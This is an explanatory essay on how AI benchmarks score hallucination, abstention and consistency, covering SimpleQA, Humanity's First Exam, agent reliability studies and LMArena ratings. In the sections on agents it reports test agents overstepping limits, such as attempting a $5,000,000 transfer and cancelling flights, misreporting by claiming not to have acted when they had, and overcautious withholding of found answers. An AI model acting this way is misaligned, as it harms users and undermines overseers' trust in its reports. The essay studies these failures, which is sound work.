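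The original argument has four authors, three of whom are or were OpenAI employees (the fourth, Vempala, is at Georgia Tech). SimpleQA is OpenAI's benchmark, and an OpenAI model graded the answers. Blaming benchmarks also spreads responsibility for hallucination beyond the companies that sell the models. However, the proofs and code are public, and the results do not favour OpenAI, since Gemini 3 Pro beats GPT-5 in every column of the table.

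A more serious difficulty, which Kalai and colleagues concede, is that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so closed-rubric tests are closer to real use. A developer who optimised for open rubrics might end up with a model that abstains when the prompt mentions a penalty and bluffs otherwise. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students, who guess less in everyday life than in exams. Students learn that caution from the consequences of being wrong, whereas a model's behaviour outside tests depends on whatever else its training rewards. A closed-rubric test could check that behaviour if its penalties suited the context of each question, as Kalai and colleagues suggest. Somebody would then have to judge how bad each error is, which open rubrics were meant to avoid.

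## The case for keeping accuracy as the main score

One reason to keep accuracy as the main score is that it is hard to decide how bad each error is. There are at least four other reasons, though none seems to have been argued as thoroughly as the case against accuracy in the *Nature* paper. One comes from psychologists who studied exams for people, and some are concessions by researchers who favour penalties.

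### Knowledge first, caution afterwards

A developer choosing a model to build on may mainly want to know how much factual knowledge it has. Supporters of accuracy as the main score argue that it measures this knowledge, which is harder to change than the model's readiness to answer. An instruction can adjust that readiness later, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned.

The best evidence for this comes from Kalai and colleagues, who reran GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on SimpleQA. They added a sentence to each question saying that only fully correct answers would earn credit, so the model should guess if unsure.

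| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

GPT-5-mini rose from 16.0% to 21.8% correct and passed o4-mini, so its lower score in the first run was due to abstentions rather than a lack of knowledge. Those abstentions were also well placed. If its original answers stayed the same, only 5.8 of the 61.7 extra answers per hundred questions were right, or about 9%, compared with 43% of the answers it gave in the first run.

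This result supports the idea that knowledge and caution are separate, but it also counts against accuracy as testers usually report it, because the model that knew less scored higher in the question-only run. People who defend accuracy on these grounds should therefore want every test prompt to ask for a best guess, which is a small change and needs no penalty.

Making a model more cautious through instructions has proved harder. Stating the stakes did not make the four frontier models in the SimpleQA experiment cautious enough, and AA-Omniscience's instruction to answer only if confident often fails too. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reports that the OpenAI model answered 57% of the benchmark's questions correctly, the highest accuracy of any model at the time, but had a hallucination rate of 86%. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 37% of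 all the questions. Claude Opus 4.7 had a hallucination rate of 36% under the same instruction.

How well an instruction works seems to depend on the task. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a review of the 2025 preprint, calls prompts and custom instructions "of little use here" but offers no data. Earn Honest Dollar's *Calling the AI bluff*, a small test from September 2026, found a large effect. The publisher, which runs a marketplace where AI agents sell services to one another, tested whether models that extract data from web pages invent values for missing fields. It built 42 pairs of pages. One page in each pair showed the answer, and the other left it out but kept a decoy, such as an old price in place of the current one.

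Sixteen models invented values for 70.7% of the missing fields when they had no guidance, and for 20.2% when the prompt told them to return "null" for anything not on the page and not to guess. Gemini 3.8 Flash went from 14 invented values out of 36 to one, and Solar Pro 4 went from 35 to 19. Each model ran only once per condition, and some of the improvement may have come from telling the models that an empty field was acceptable.

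The task is also easier than recalling facts, because a model can check a page for a missing price but can't inspect its own memory in the same way. When Zong and colleagues prompted GPT-5 mini to be careful on SimpleQA Verified, it answered fewer questions, but its answers were no more reliable. So caution can be added afterwards for some jobs, but current evidence doesn't support relying on a prompt to add it for factual recall.

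### What exams for people suggest

If accuracy measures knowledge, a score that penalizes wrong answers measures both knowledge and attitude to risk. Researchers on human testing have debated this for decades under the name of formula scoring. The usual formula deducts 1/(k − 1) of a point for a wrong answer to a question with k options. The old SAT, the American college admission test, had five options per question, so it deducted a quarter of a point. Putting L = 1/(k − 1) into the threshold formula gives t = 1/k, the chance that a blind guess is right. A blind guess therefore gains nothing on average, and anyone who can rule out even one option should answer.

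Suppose two students each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and can rule out two of the five options on each of the other 40. If a wrong answer loses a quarter of a point, guessing among the remaining three options earns 1/3 − (2/3 × 1/4), or a sixth of a point, on average. The student who guesses on all 40 can expect about 66.7 points, and the one who leaves them blank gets 60. Even with the penalty, the student who is more willing to guess can expect a higher score than one who knows just as much.

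In their 1993 article *To Guess or Not to Guess*, David Budescu and Maya Bar-Hillel showed that under the usual penalty for wrong answers, a test-taker who wants the highest expected score never does worse by answering than by omitting. Instructions that discourage guessing are therefore bad advice for that person. Real test-takers may misjudge how likely they are to be right, or care about something besides the expected score, and it is very hard to write instructions that suit them all. Budescu and Bar-Hillel preferred to count only right answers, because then everyone has the same simple reason to answer every question. The SAT dropped its penalty for wrong answers in 2016.

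Chile's national university admission exam also used to deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong answer. In a 2020 *PNAS* paper, *The Impact of Penalties for Wrong Answers on the Gender Gap in Test Scores*, Katherine Coffman and David Klinowski compared results from before and after Chile dropped the penalty. Women had skipped more questions than men under the penalty, and removing it cut that gap by 70%. The gap in scores also narrowed, mainly among high-performing candidates and in mathematics, social science and chemistry. Because the whole country changed at once, the study compares different cohorts of students rather than randomly assigned groups. Still, it suggests that scores under the penalty partly reflected something besides knowledge of the subject.

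A language model's penalised score can depend on more than its knowledge, too. Wang and colleagues raised GPT-5-mini's score without changing its answers, just by applying the threshold rule to the confidence it had stated, so the low score had reflected poor decisions about when to answer as well as gaps in knowledge. A tester who wants to know only what a model has learned has good reason to follow Budescu and Bar-Hillel and ask for an answer to every question. This approach may suit models better than students, since GPT-5-mini left only 1.5% of the questions unanswered when told to guess.

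The exam analogy is weaker as an argument about the main score. A student's answers in an admission test are used only to measure what the student knows, so the student's attitude to risk is noise. But people act on a model's answers, so when they choose a model, they are also choosing how it behaves when unsure.

The penalties also have different purposes. The quarter-point penalty cancels the gain from blind guessing and is not meant to reflect the harm a false statement does. Under AA-Omniscience's larger penalty, the student with a one in three chance would lose a third of a point per guess on average and would do better to leave the question blank. Budescu and Bar-Hillel's proof that answering is never worse does not apply there, but their worry about misjudged confidence applies more strongly because each misjudgement loses more points.

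### No single penalty fits every use

A benchmark with a fixed penalty reflects a single view of how bad an error is. Kalai and colleagues accept that this is a problem. They think the 50% threshold built into the net score does not suit every purpose, and warn that a poorly chosen score lets an overconfident or underconfident model beat one that behaves ideally.

At a penalty of 1, a model that is 60% sure of an answer gains 0.2 points on average by answering. For a user who considers an error nine times as bad as a right answer is good, the same answer is worth 0.6 − (0.4 × 9), or −3. The benchmark would reward the model for giving an answer that this user would much rather it withheld. The same penalty can also discourage answers that a user wants. Someone who wants names to look up in a library catalogue loses little from a wrong suggestion, and would want the model to answer even when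 it is only 20% sure.

However, scoring by accuracy also sets a penalty for errors, and that penalty is zero, which suits only people who don't mind errors at all. Kalai and colleagues say the 50% threshold is arguably better. With either their open rubrics or Ravikumar's range of penalties, the tester wouldn't have to decide how bad an error is.

The size of the penalty also matters less often than the argument implies. If one model gets more questions right and fewer wrong than another, it scores higher at every penalty. In the February 2026 experiment on SimpleQA, with no extra instructions and no consistency check, Gemini 3 Pro had the most right answers and the fewest wrong ones of the four models, so it would come first whatever the penalty. Claude Opus 4.5 came last on accuracy but made far fewer errors than Grok 4 or GPT-5. Based on the published scores, it would pass Grok 4 at a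 penalty of about 0.7 and GPT-5 at about 0.9. A reader needs to decide how bad errors are only when choosing among those three.

Leaderboards need a score to rank models by, and company announcements will probably keep quoting a single number. But the top model can change with the subject. When Jackson and colleagues launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led overall and in law, GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health. The researchers advised readers to choose a model for its intended use instead of taking the overall leader. That advice is sensible, but it is a reason to distrust any single score, including accuracy.

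Another way to avoid choosing a penalty is to write questions on which guesses almost never succeed. The Algorithmic Bridge gives the example of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles in which the test-taker works out a rule from a few examples and must then produce a whole grid of coloured squares, so a lucky guess is very unlikely. This removes most of the reward for blind guessing, but it still doesn't reward a model for abstaining. Such questions are also hard to write about facts. SimpleQA is not multiple choice, yet GPT-5-mini still gained almost six points on it by guessing.

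### When a failed attempt is cheap

An error does little harm if the user can detect it at once and try again. A programmer can run code against tests, and a proof checker can verify a formal proof. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem on each try. Ten independent tries give it a 65% chance of solving the problem at least once, and the tests show which one worked. If the harm from checking and discarding a failure is a hundredth of the benefit of a solution, the right penalty for an error is about 0.01, and the model should try whenever its chance of success is above about 1%. Accuracy, which has no penalty for errors, is close enough to that score to use instead.

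Jackson and colleagues argue that a model should never make up factual information, but they grant that in other contexts, such as coding new features, "attempts that might not work are useful". AA-Omniscience penalises only errors in factual knowledge. Its software engineering questions test what a model knows about subjects such as Python libraries, not whether it can write a working program.

Some invented facts in code are also easy to catch. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of hallucination in conversations, counts a coding answer as hallucinated if it installs a package, imports a module or calls a function that doesn't exist. One of its examples is a call to `read_jsonl` in the data library pandas, which has no such function. A program will stop with an error message when it reaches that line.

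Checking prose takes much longer. To test their automatic judge, Fan and colleagues asked two postgraduate students to extract and check the claims in ten answers to research questions. The students had to understand the cited papers first, so the work took around ten hours for a little over 120 claims, or about five minutes per claim. Few users will spend an hour checking a single answer, so an error of this kind is likely to get through.

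The argument covers fewer benchmarks than it may seem to, because a tester can check answers against a key that the user generally doesn't have. Of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues surveyed, SWE-bench fits well, since a software project often has tests to run. IFEval fits for instructions that a user can check at a glance, such as avoiding commas. But a student who asks for the answer to a competition mathematics problem often has no quick way to tell whether it is right. Even the tester's check can fail. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that language models used as judges sometimes mark long, incorrect mathematical answers as correct, which rewards bluffing even where the right answer is not in dispute.

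### Whether search and better models will make errors rare

The remaining argument is that the problem will go away without a change in scoring, because models that can search the web have less need to guess and newer models know more. This has largely happened on SimpleQA, where Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search reaches 95.1% accuracy. About 3% of the questions are faulty, so there is little room left to improve. On LongFact, a test of long answers about well-documented topics, GPT-5 models reach a hallucination rate of around 1% without searching. The best net score on AA-Omniscience has also risen quickly, from slightly above zero in November 2025 to 67 on a revised version of the benchmark by December 2026.

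Fan and colleagues built HalluHard because tests like SimpleQA had become too easy for models with search. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions in each conversation. The tested model must cite a source for its factual claims. Outside coding, another model splits the answers into separate claims, and an automatic judge looks up the cited source and reads the full text where it can.

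A claim counts as hallucinated if its citation is wrong or the source doesn't support it. One flagged claim cited the real SimpleQA paper and said its questions covered "time-sensitive knowledge", but SimpleQA requires answers that don't change over time. A judge that checked only whether the paper existed would have missed the error. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of these three subjects and checked up to five claims per answer. In coding, they used all 200 questions and measured the share of answers that contained at least one invention.

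The table shows hallucination rates for some of the models, in percent.

| Model | Average | Coding | Medical | Research | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1 | 71.0 | 95.3 | 96.9 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5 | 71.8 | 50.3 | 92.8 | 91.1 | 52.8 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 53.8 | 32.2 | 74.0 | 75.3 | 33.5 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 38.2 | 15.8 | 48.8 | 52.6 | 35.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 25.7 | 85.6 | 84.0 | 44.8 |
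| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 30.2 | 29.0 | 29.2 | 29.6 | 33.0 |

Larger and newer models did better, and search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate. But the best configuration still had a rate of 30%, and search made GPT-5.2 slightly worse on legal questions and Claude slightly worse on coding. More reasoning didn't always help either. GPT-5.2 did much better on legal questions with some reasoning than with none, but Claude Opus 4.5 had almost the same rate at low, medium and high effort.

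Search prevented most wrong references but did less to ensure that the cited sources supported the claims. On research questions, it cut the share of Claude's claims with a wrong reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and GPT-5.2's from 28.1% to 6.4%. With search, the cited source still failed to support 29.5% of Claude's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's. Fan and colleagues attribute this partly to papers available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. Better tools should fix that. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer also turned up again later in the conversation.

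These rates don't measure the share of everyday statements that are false, because Fan and colleagues chose hard subjects and counted a true claim with the wrong citation as a hallucination. The models without search had to cite sources from memory, which is hard. The automatic judge agreed with the two students 87.9% of the time on whether a source supported a claim, while the students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. All these models have successors, which may well do better. Even so, the results show that near-perfect scores on short questions with search do not carry over to long, cited answers.

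A searching model also has to recognise what it doesn't know and look for the right thing. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a question about MCP, the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools. A model that expands the acronym as "Multi Client Persistence" will search for the wrong phrase. Models with search also differ in how readily they guess. Kirgis (2025) reported in *Latest updates and insights from the HAL community on Twitter* that on AssistantBench, a test of general web search, GPT-5 guessed less often than OpenAI's older o3 and was right more often when it answered.

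To study where guessing persists, Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and papers and others about real but obscure ones. Models were more likely to abstain when the item didn't exist, and struggled more with the obscure ones. This is probably because a model has no trace of an invented paper in its training data, but may have a faint trace of an obscure one, which gives a guess some chance of being right. As models learn more, they may recognise some of those obscure items properly, but they will also pick up faint traces of others.

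Some questions will remain unanswerable however good models become. Kalai and colleagues point out that nobody can look up a birthday that was never published, and that some questions have no answer at all. Accuracy still doesn't reward a model for abstaining on such questions.

If errors do become rare, a small penalty will hardly affect the scores. A model that gets 95% of questions right and 5% wrong scores 95 on accuracy and 90 at a penalty of 1. At a penalty of 9, for uses where errors are very harmful, it scores 50, while a model that gets the same 95% right and abstains on the rest still scores 95.

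## The case for measuring consistency across repeated attempts

Rare errors add up when a model performs many steps in a row. If it gets each step right 97% of the time, and any mistake spoils the result, a 23-step automated process will fail more often than it succeeds. Some researchers therefore call a model reliable only if it succeeds every time, including on easy questions that it has no good reason to decline. On this view, better scoring of abstentions would still miss much of what users need. Someone who asks a model to count the mugs in a photograph wants the right number on every attempt and has little use for "I don't know".

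### pass@k and pass^k

Testers who run a task several times can report the results in two ways. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

A model that is right 97% of the time succeeds four times running with a probability of 0.97⁴, or about 89%.

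| Chance of success on one attempt | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 68% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 94% | 6% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 66% |
| 97% | over 99.99% | 89% |
| 99% | over 99.99% | 96% |

The top row shows a blind guess among four options. Such guesses score even higher on pass@4 than on accuracy, but close to zero on pass^4. pass@k suits a programmer who can test ten attempts and keep the one that works, while pass^k suits a company whose customers each get one attempt.

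In practice, a model's errors are usually concentrated on particular questions. Suppose a model always gets the same 97 questions out of 100 right and the other three wrong. Its accuracy and pass^4 are both 97%. A model with 97% accuracy can therefore have a pass^4 anywhere between about 89% and 97%, and a single run cannot show where in that range it falls.

Testers often run more than k attempts per question, which gives a steadier estimate of pass^k. If a model gets five of six attempts right, 5 of the 15 possible sets of four attempts contain no errors, so the estimate of pass^4 for that question is one third.

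### Humanity's First Exam

On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark built around pass^k. In the paper, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) argue that most benchmarks measure the hardest things a model can do and so hide its failures on elementary tasks.

The 544 prompts form 136 families, each with a seed prompt and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. One prompt shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Kelly and colleagues wanted seeds that are easy to explain, need no expertise and make a failure look absurd. They tried each seed four times on five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and kept it only if at least one model got it wrong at least once.

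The main score, family pass^4, gives a model credit for a family of prompts only if all 16 answers are correct, from four attempts at each of the four prompts (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The testers sampled every prompt six times and gave the models no web search or code tools. They keep 432 of the prompts private to make it harder for developers to tune models to the test (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

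Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five got between 96% and 98% of single attempts right and scored 100% on family pass@4, so they could solve every family. On family pass^4 they averaged 85.8%, from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The weakest model scored 18.6%. Claude Fable 5.2, which leads AA-Omniscience on net score, scored 73.7%, so a model can rank first on a measure that penalises factual errors and still be inconsistent on easy tasks.

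A model that was right 97% of the time and made its errors independently would pass only 61% of families, since 0.97¹⁶ is about 0.61. The top five models did much better, so their errors must cluster in a small number of families. Clustered errors are better for a developer than the same number of scattered ones, because they show where to look.

Many of those errors involve images. Mistakes of visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the benchmark. Misjudging a position, direction or path made up 31%, and miscounting objects 23%. This is partly because 58% of the prompts include an image, but a prompt with an image still produced at least about twice as many wrong answers as one without. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text and symbols.

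The results do not show how often models fail at everyday tasks, because Kelly and colleagues selected seeds that at least one model had already failed. They also do not show that models are less consistent than people. Faisal reports that the human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the leading models' scores. If the raters' errors were independent, they would pass only about 21% of the families, although human errors presumably cluster too.

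### Agents that act as well as answer

Kelly and colleagues limited their benchmark to single questions and answers. Consistency matters more for an agent, a language model that can use tools to search the web, edit files or change a booking. If an agent refuses a customer's refund, it doesn't help that customer that the agent would have approved the same request on most other days.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues at Princeton, 2026) draws on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous. It divides reliability into four dimensions, with twelve measures in total.

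| Dimension | What they measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs agree in outcome, in the types of action taken, in their order and in cost |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives when tools fail, data formats change or the user rephrases the request |
| Predictability | Calibration, whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures, and the Brier score |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how bad the violations are |

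Abstention fits best under predictability, since an agent that can tell when it is likely to fail could stop or ask for help. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) keeps the four dimensions and adds recoverability and governability for systems that act on the outside world or retain memory.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires web browsing and work with files, and 26 from τ-bench, where an agent serves airline customers. (They trace pass^k to the 2024 τ-bench paper by Shunyu Yao and colleagues.) They ran each task five times, paraphrased the instructions, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and asked the agents afterwards how confident they were. Where they could, they turned off the random sampling that varies a model's output, so their results may overstate the models' consistency.

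Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench over the two years and barely at all on GAIA, although accuracy rose substantially. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. Most handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the request was reworded without changing its meaning. Calibration and compliance with rules improved noticeably in recent models, but on GAIA, confidence became no better at separating successes from failures.

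The measure of outcome consistency needs careful reading. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its score for that task is

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

and the benchmark score is the average over all tasks. An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1. One that succeeds three times out of five scores 0.04. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, because Rabanser and colleagues want to measure consistency separately from ability. An agent with 60% accuracy can therefore score anywhere from 0.04, if it succeeds three times in five on every task, to 1, if it always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the rest. They reasonably prefer the second agent, whose owner can learn which tasks to keep away from it.

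But the formula also makes some progress look like decline. If a new model solves a hard task three times out of five, where its predecessor always failed, outcome consistency on that task drops from 1 to 0.04. This may partly explain the finding that small models are often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues attribute that finding to large models having more ways to solve a problem. pass^k avoids this problem because it gives no credit for failing every time.

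They also answer the objection that a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway. On realistic tasks, current agents fall far short of the 100% accuracy that would make them perfectly consistent, and two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. They grant that consistency is not always desirable, since a brainstorming tool should not produce the same ideas every time. How much reliability an agent needs also depends on whether someone checks its work. An agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be useful to a programmer who reviews each change, but it is not fit to run unattended.

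The evidence comes from two benchmarks, each with one agent setup, so the trends may not hold elsewhere. Even so, by November 2026 the Princeton University team had paused adding new models to its *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* to concentrate on measuring reliability.

### When an agent should stop

Repeated attempts show whether an agent finishes a task every time, but sometimes the agent should not finish it. Most agent benchmarks score only completion, which creates an incentive that *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) calls "compliance bias". In AgentBench's database tasks, for example, an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number gets the same score as one that checked. In WebArena, a test of web navigation, an agent that uses turns to check may reach the step limit and get no credit.

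They cite *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Princeton leaderboard and observes that graders of web agents give zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. This is the same problem as scoring "I don't know" no higher than a wrong answer, but the consequences are more serious. A wrong answer about a birthday may mislead someone, whereas a leaked card number or a deleted file can do harm that no later correction undoes. The paper also reports that agents in flight-booking tasks sometimes charged the wrong credit card, an error that current evaluations rarely detect or penalise.

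Simply rewarding agents for stopping would create the opposite problem, excessive caution. AssistantBench includes an instruction not to guess, which Kapoor and colleagues found lowered the accuracy of some models. Claude Opus 4.1 withheld answers even after finding the right information, because it was not sure the information was sufficient. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tried a safeguard that blocks an agent's next action when information, verification or permission is missing. Across 144 scenarios, it stopped 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions, but it also hindered some authorised tasks, on which usability ranged from 75% to 92%.

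A fair test has to detect both acting when the agent should abstain and abstaining when it should act. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The agent should carry out one task in each pair and refuse or ask for clarification on the other, which differs by a single change, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two conflicting records. The main score, paired accuracy, is the share of pairs in which the agent gets both tasks right. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that ignores the content and acts with probability q gets both right with probability q(1 − q), which is at most 25%.

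Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models at 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 was practically level at 59.4%. Gemini acted correctly on 90.5% of the tasks it should have done and held back on 65.4% of those it should not have done, while Claude's figures were 76.5% and 79.0%. The averages across all models were 80.6% and 59.1%. A model that completed the first task of a pair was, if anything, slightly less likely to stop on the second, so a buyer can learn almost nothing about a model's restraint from its completion score.

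Some of the failures would be serious outside a simulation. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook a particular seat, several models cancelled the flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three tried to transfer $5,000,000 and failed only because the simulated account held too little money. In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have stopped, it took the action and then told the user that it had not. However, Liu and colleagues ran each task only once, so they could not tell whether an agent that stopped correctly would do so again.

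Other new benchmarks also give credit for restraint. *DISCERN* (2026), a test of scientific reasoning, awards up to 83.3 points out of 100 for justifiably declining to propose a hypothesis. In *DrugTargetWorld* (2026), where agents search simulated patient data for drug targets, answering "unknown" about the direction of an effect earns half a point, the same as a coin flip earns on average. The benchmark also awards 15 points for nominating no targets when none exist. In one round of testing, six of the eight runs that earned those points ended without submitting anything. A grader that checks only the final result cannot easily tell restraint from a failure to finish. In *DISCERN*, by contrast, 33.3 of the 83.3 points go only to an agent that engages with the finding in question, and the rest depend on the quality of its reasoning.

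### Consistently wrong

A model can make the same error every time. For example, it may have learned a false date or always misread the same kind of diagram. Repeating the question will reveal the error only to someone who already has the right answer, and users usually don't. The table compares three hypothetical models, each of which answers 100 questions four times.

| Behaviour | Accuracy | Net score | pass^4 | Outcome consistency |
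|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right on 80, always abstains on 20 | 80% | 80 | 80% | 1 |
| Always right on 80, always wrong on 20 | 80% | 60 | 80% | 1 |
| Right on 80% of attempts at every question, otherwise wrong | 80% | 60 | 41% | 0.36 |

All three models have the same accuracy. Net score distinguishes the model that abstains from the other two, but it does not distinguish steady errors from erratic ones. pass^4 identifies the erratic model but scores "I don't know" the same as a confident falsehood. Erratic errors are less dangerous in one way, because a user who asks twice will often notice that the answers differ, but asking twice does not reveal a steady error.

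The proof that abstaining is never the best response still applies to pass^k, because pass^k scores an abstention as zero. The reward for guessing becomes very small, though, because a guess with a 30% chance of being right has less than a 1% chance of being right four times in a row. A developer who optimised for pass^4 would therefore have little reason to make a model bluff, but also no reason to teach it to abstain. A tester could encourage both consistency and honesty about ignorance by repeating each question and deducting points for every wrong answer. Neither Humanity's First Exam nor AgentAbstain does this.

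Consistency scores are also unusually sensitive to grading mistakes. If a grader rejected 1% of correct answers at random, a perfect model would score 99% on single attempts but pass only 85% of families on a test that requires 16 right answers per family. Humanity's First Exam reduces this risk by using short answers that are easy to grade objectively. Agent benchmarks are at greater risk. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) points out that when a grader skips a run, the resulting zero looks like a failure by the agent. It identified three errors in the Princeton leaderboard, and the maintainers reproduced and disclosed them within five weeks. On a successor to τ-bench, one announced grading correction moved a model from ninth place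 to a tie for fifth.

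## Whether users want a model that admits it does not know

Penalising errors makes sense if a false answer leaves users worse off than no answer. Users may not see it that way, though, and a developer still has to persuade them to use a more cautious chatbot. Wei Xing, an AI researcher at the University of Sheffield, thinks many would stop using it.

### The commercial objection

Xing argued in *The Conversation* in September 2025, soon after OpenAI released its preprint, that people are used to getting a confident answer to almost any question and would soon abandon a chatbot that kept declining to answer. He accepts that the proposed scoring could reduce hallucinations. Slashdot's *AI hallucinates because it's trained to fake answers it doesn't know* quotes him from a *Science* news report as saying "Fixing hallucinations would kill the product". A University of Sheffield (2026) podcast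 with Xing suggests that developers could eliminate these errors but may choose to keep them.

Xing imagines ChatGPT saying "I don't know" to 30% of queries, and calls this a conservative estimate based on the preprint's analysis. The preprint contains no such figure. Its closest figure is the hypothetical 20% in OpenAI's birthday example, which concerns a pretrained model's errors and is little help in estimating how often a finished chatbot would decline the questions people actually ask.

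A rough check suggests that a 30% abstention rate would be high for everyday use. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of SimpleQA, a set of deliberately hard questions. If it abstained at that rate on equally hard queries and answered all the others, nearly half of all queries would have to be that hard for it to abstain on 30% overall. People also ask chatbots to draft emails and fix code, tasks where "I don't know" seldom arises.

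However, the figure could be too low for a chatbot that must make almost no errors on hard questions. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong. To cut that to 5% by abstaining, the model also had to withhold 52% of its right answers. It would therefore decline about 60% of the questions.

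The model has to withhold so many right answers because calibration doesn't guarantee that its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that gives 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in choosing which answers to withhold. Researchers measure this separation with AUROC, the chance that a model is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Confidence assigned at random gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The simulated model had an AUROC of 0.71, and Yona and colleagues found values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 in earlier studies of factual questions. Even at 0.85, a model would have to withhold about 28% of its right answers to reach the 5% target.

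Few people propose a target that strict for a general chatbot. At an error penalty of 1, a calibrated model withholds only answers more likely to be wrong than right, so most of the answers it withholds are wrong. Xing's objection is therefore strongest against heavy penalties.

An unsure model also has options between bluffing and declining to answer. Yona and colleagues want models to hedge uncertain answers to match their internal confidence, and would reserve the word "hallucination" for errors that a model states confidently. If a model is 60% sure of each of a hundred answers, abstaining loses about 60 correct ones, whereas hedging keeps them and warns the user that some may be wrong. A model can also leave out the doubtful detail, as in OpenAI's example of answering "Sometime in autumn" when it is unsure of the exact date.

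Yona and colleagues consider the objection that users prefer decisive answers. They reply that their proposal doesn't cover creative writing, and that a model can flag a single date or line of code without interrupting the user. That is a reasonable design, but they offer no evidence that users would like it.

### How LMArena turns votes into ratings

LMArena, a website that began as Chatbot Arena, has the largest public record of which language model answers people prefer. Visitors ask their own questions and vote between answers from two models, whose names they see only after voting.

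LMArena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors from pairwise results. Each model gets a strength β, and the chance that model A beats model B depends on the difference:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

A computer finds the model strengths that best fit all the votes at once. Two models with equal strengths each have a 50% chance of winning. The formula doesn't include whether an answer is true, so correctness affects the rating only when it affects votes.

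In 2024, some of the rankings looked odd. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked above larger models that many users thought were better. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, tested whether presentation explained this by adding style to the formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γz))

Here z measures how far the two answers differ in style, and γ measures how much that difference sways voters. For length, z starts from the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their combined length. This ratio is 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, and 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. The full version has similar terms for headings, bold text and lists. The leaderboard can rank models by β alone, which estimates how they would do if their answers had the same style.

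Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first. Li and colleagues warn that the analysis is observational. An answer may be longer because it includes the reasoning, in which case the adjustment removes some real quality along with the padding.

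Arena, as the site is now called, later extended the method to emojis and to how positive or negative an answer sounds. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that controls for length, formatting and loading time.

None of these adjustments accounts for accuracy, so a long fabrication gets the same correction as an equally long true answer. Style control may raise the score of a model that abstains, since "I don't know" is usually short and the formula attributes part of the lost vote to length. But it would raise the score of a model with short false answers by the same amount.

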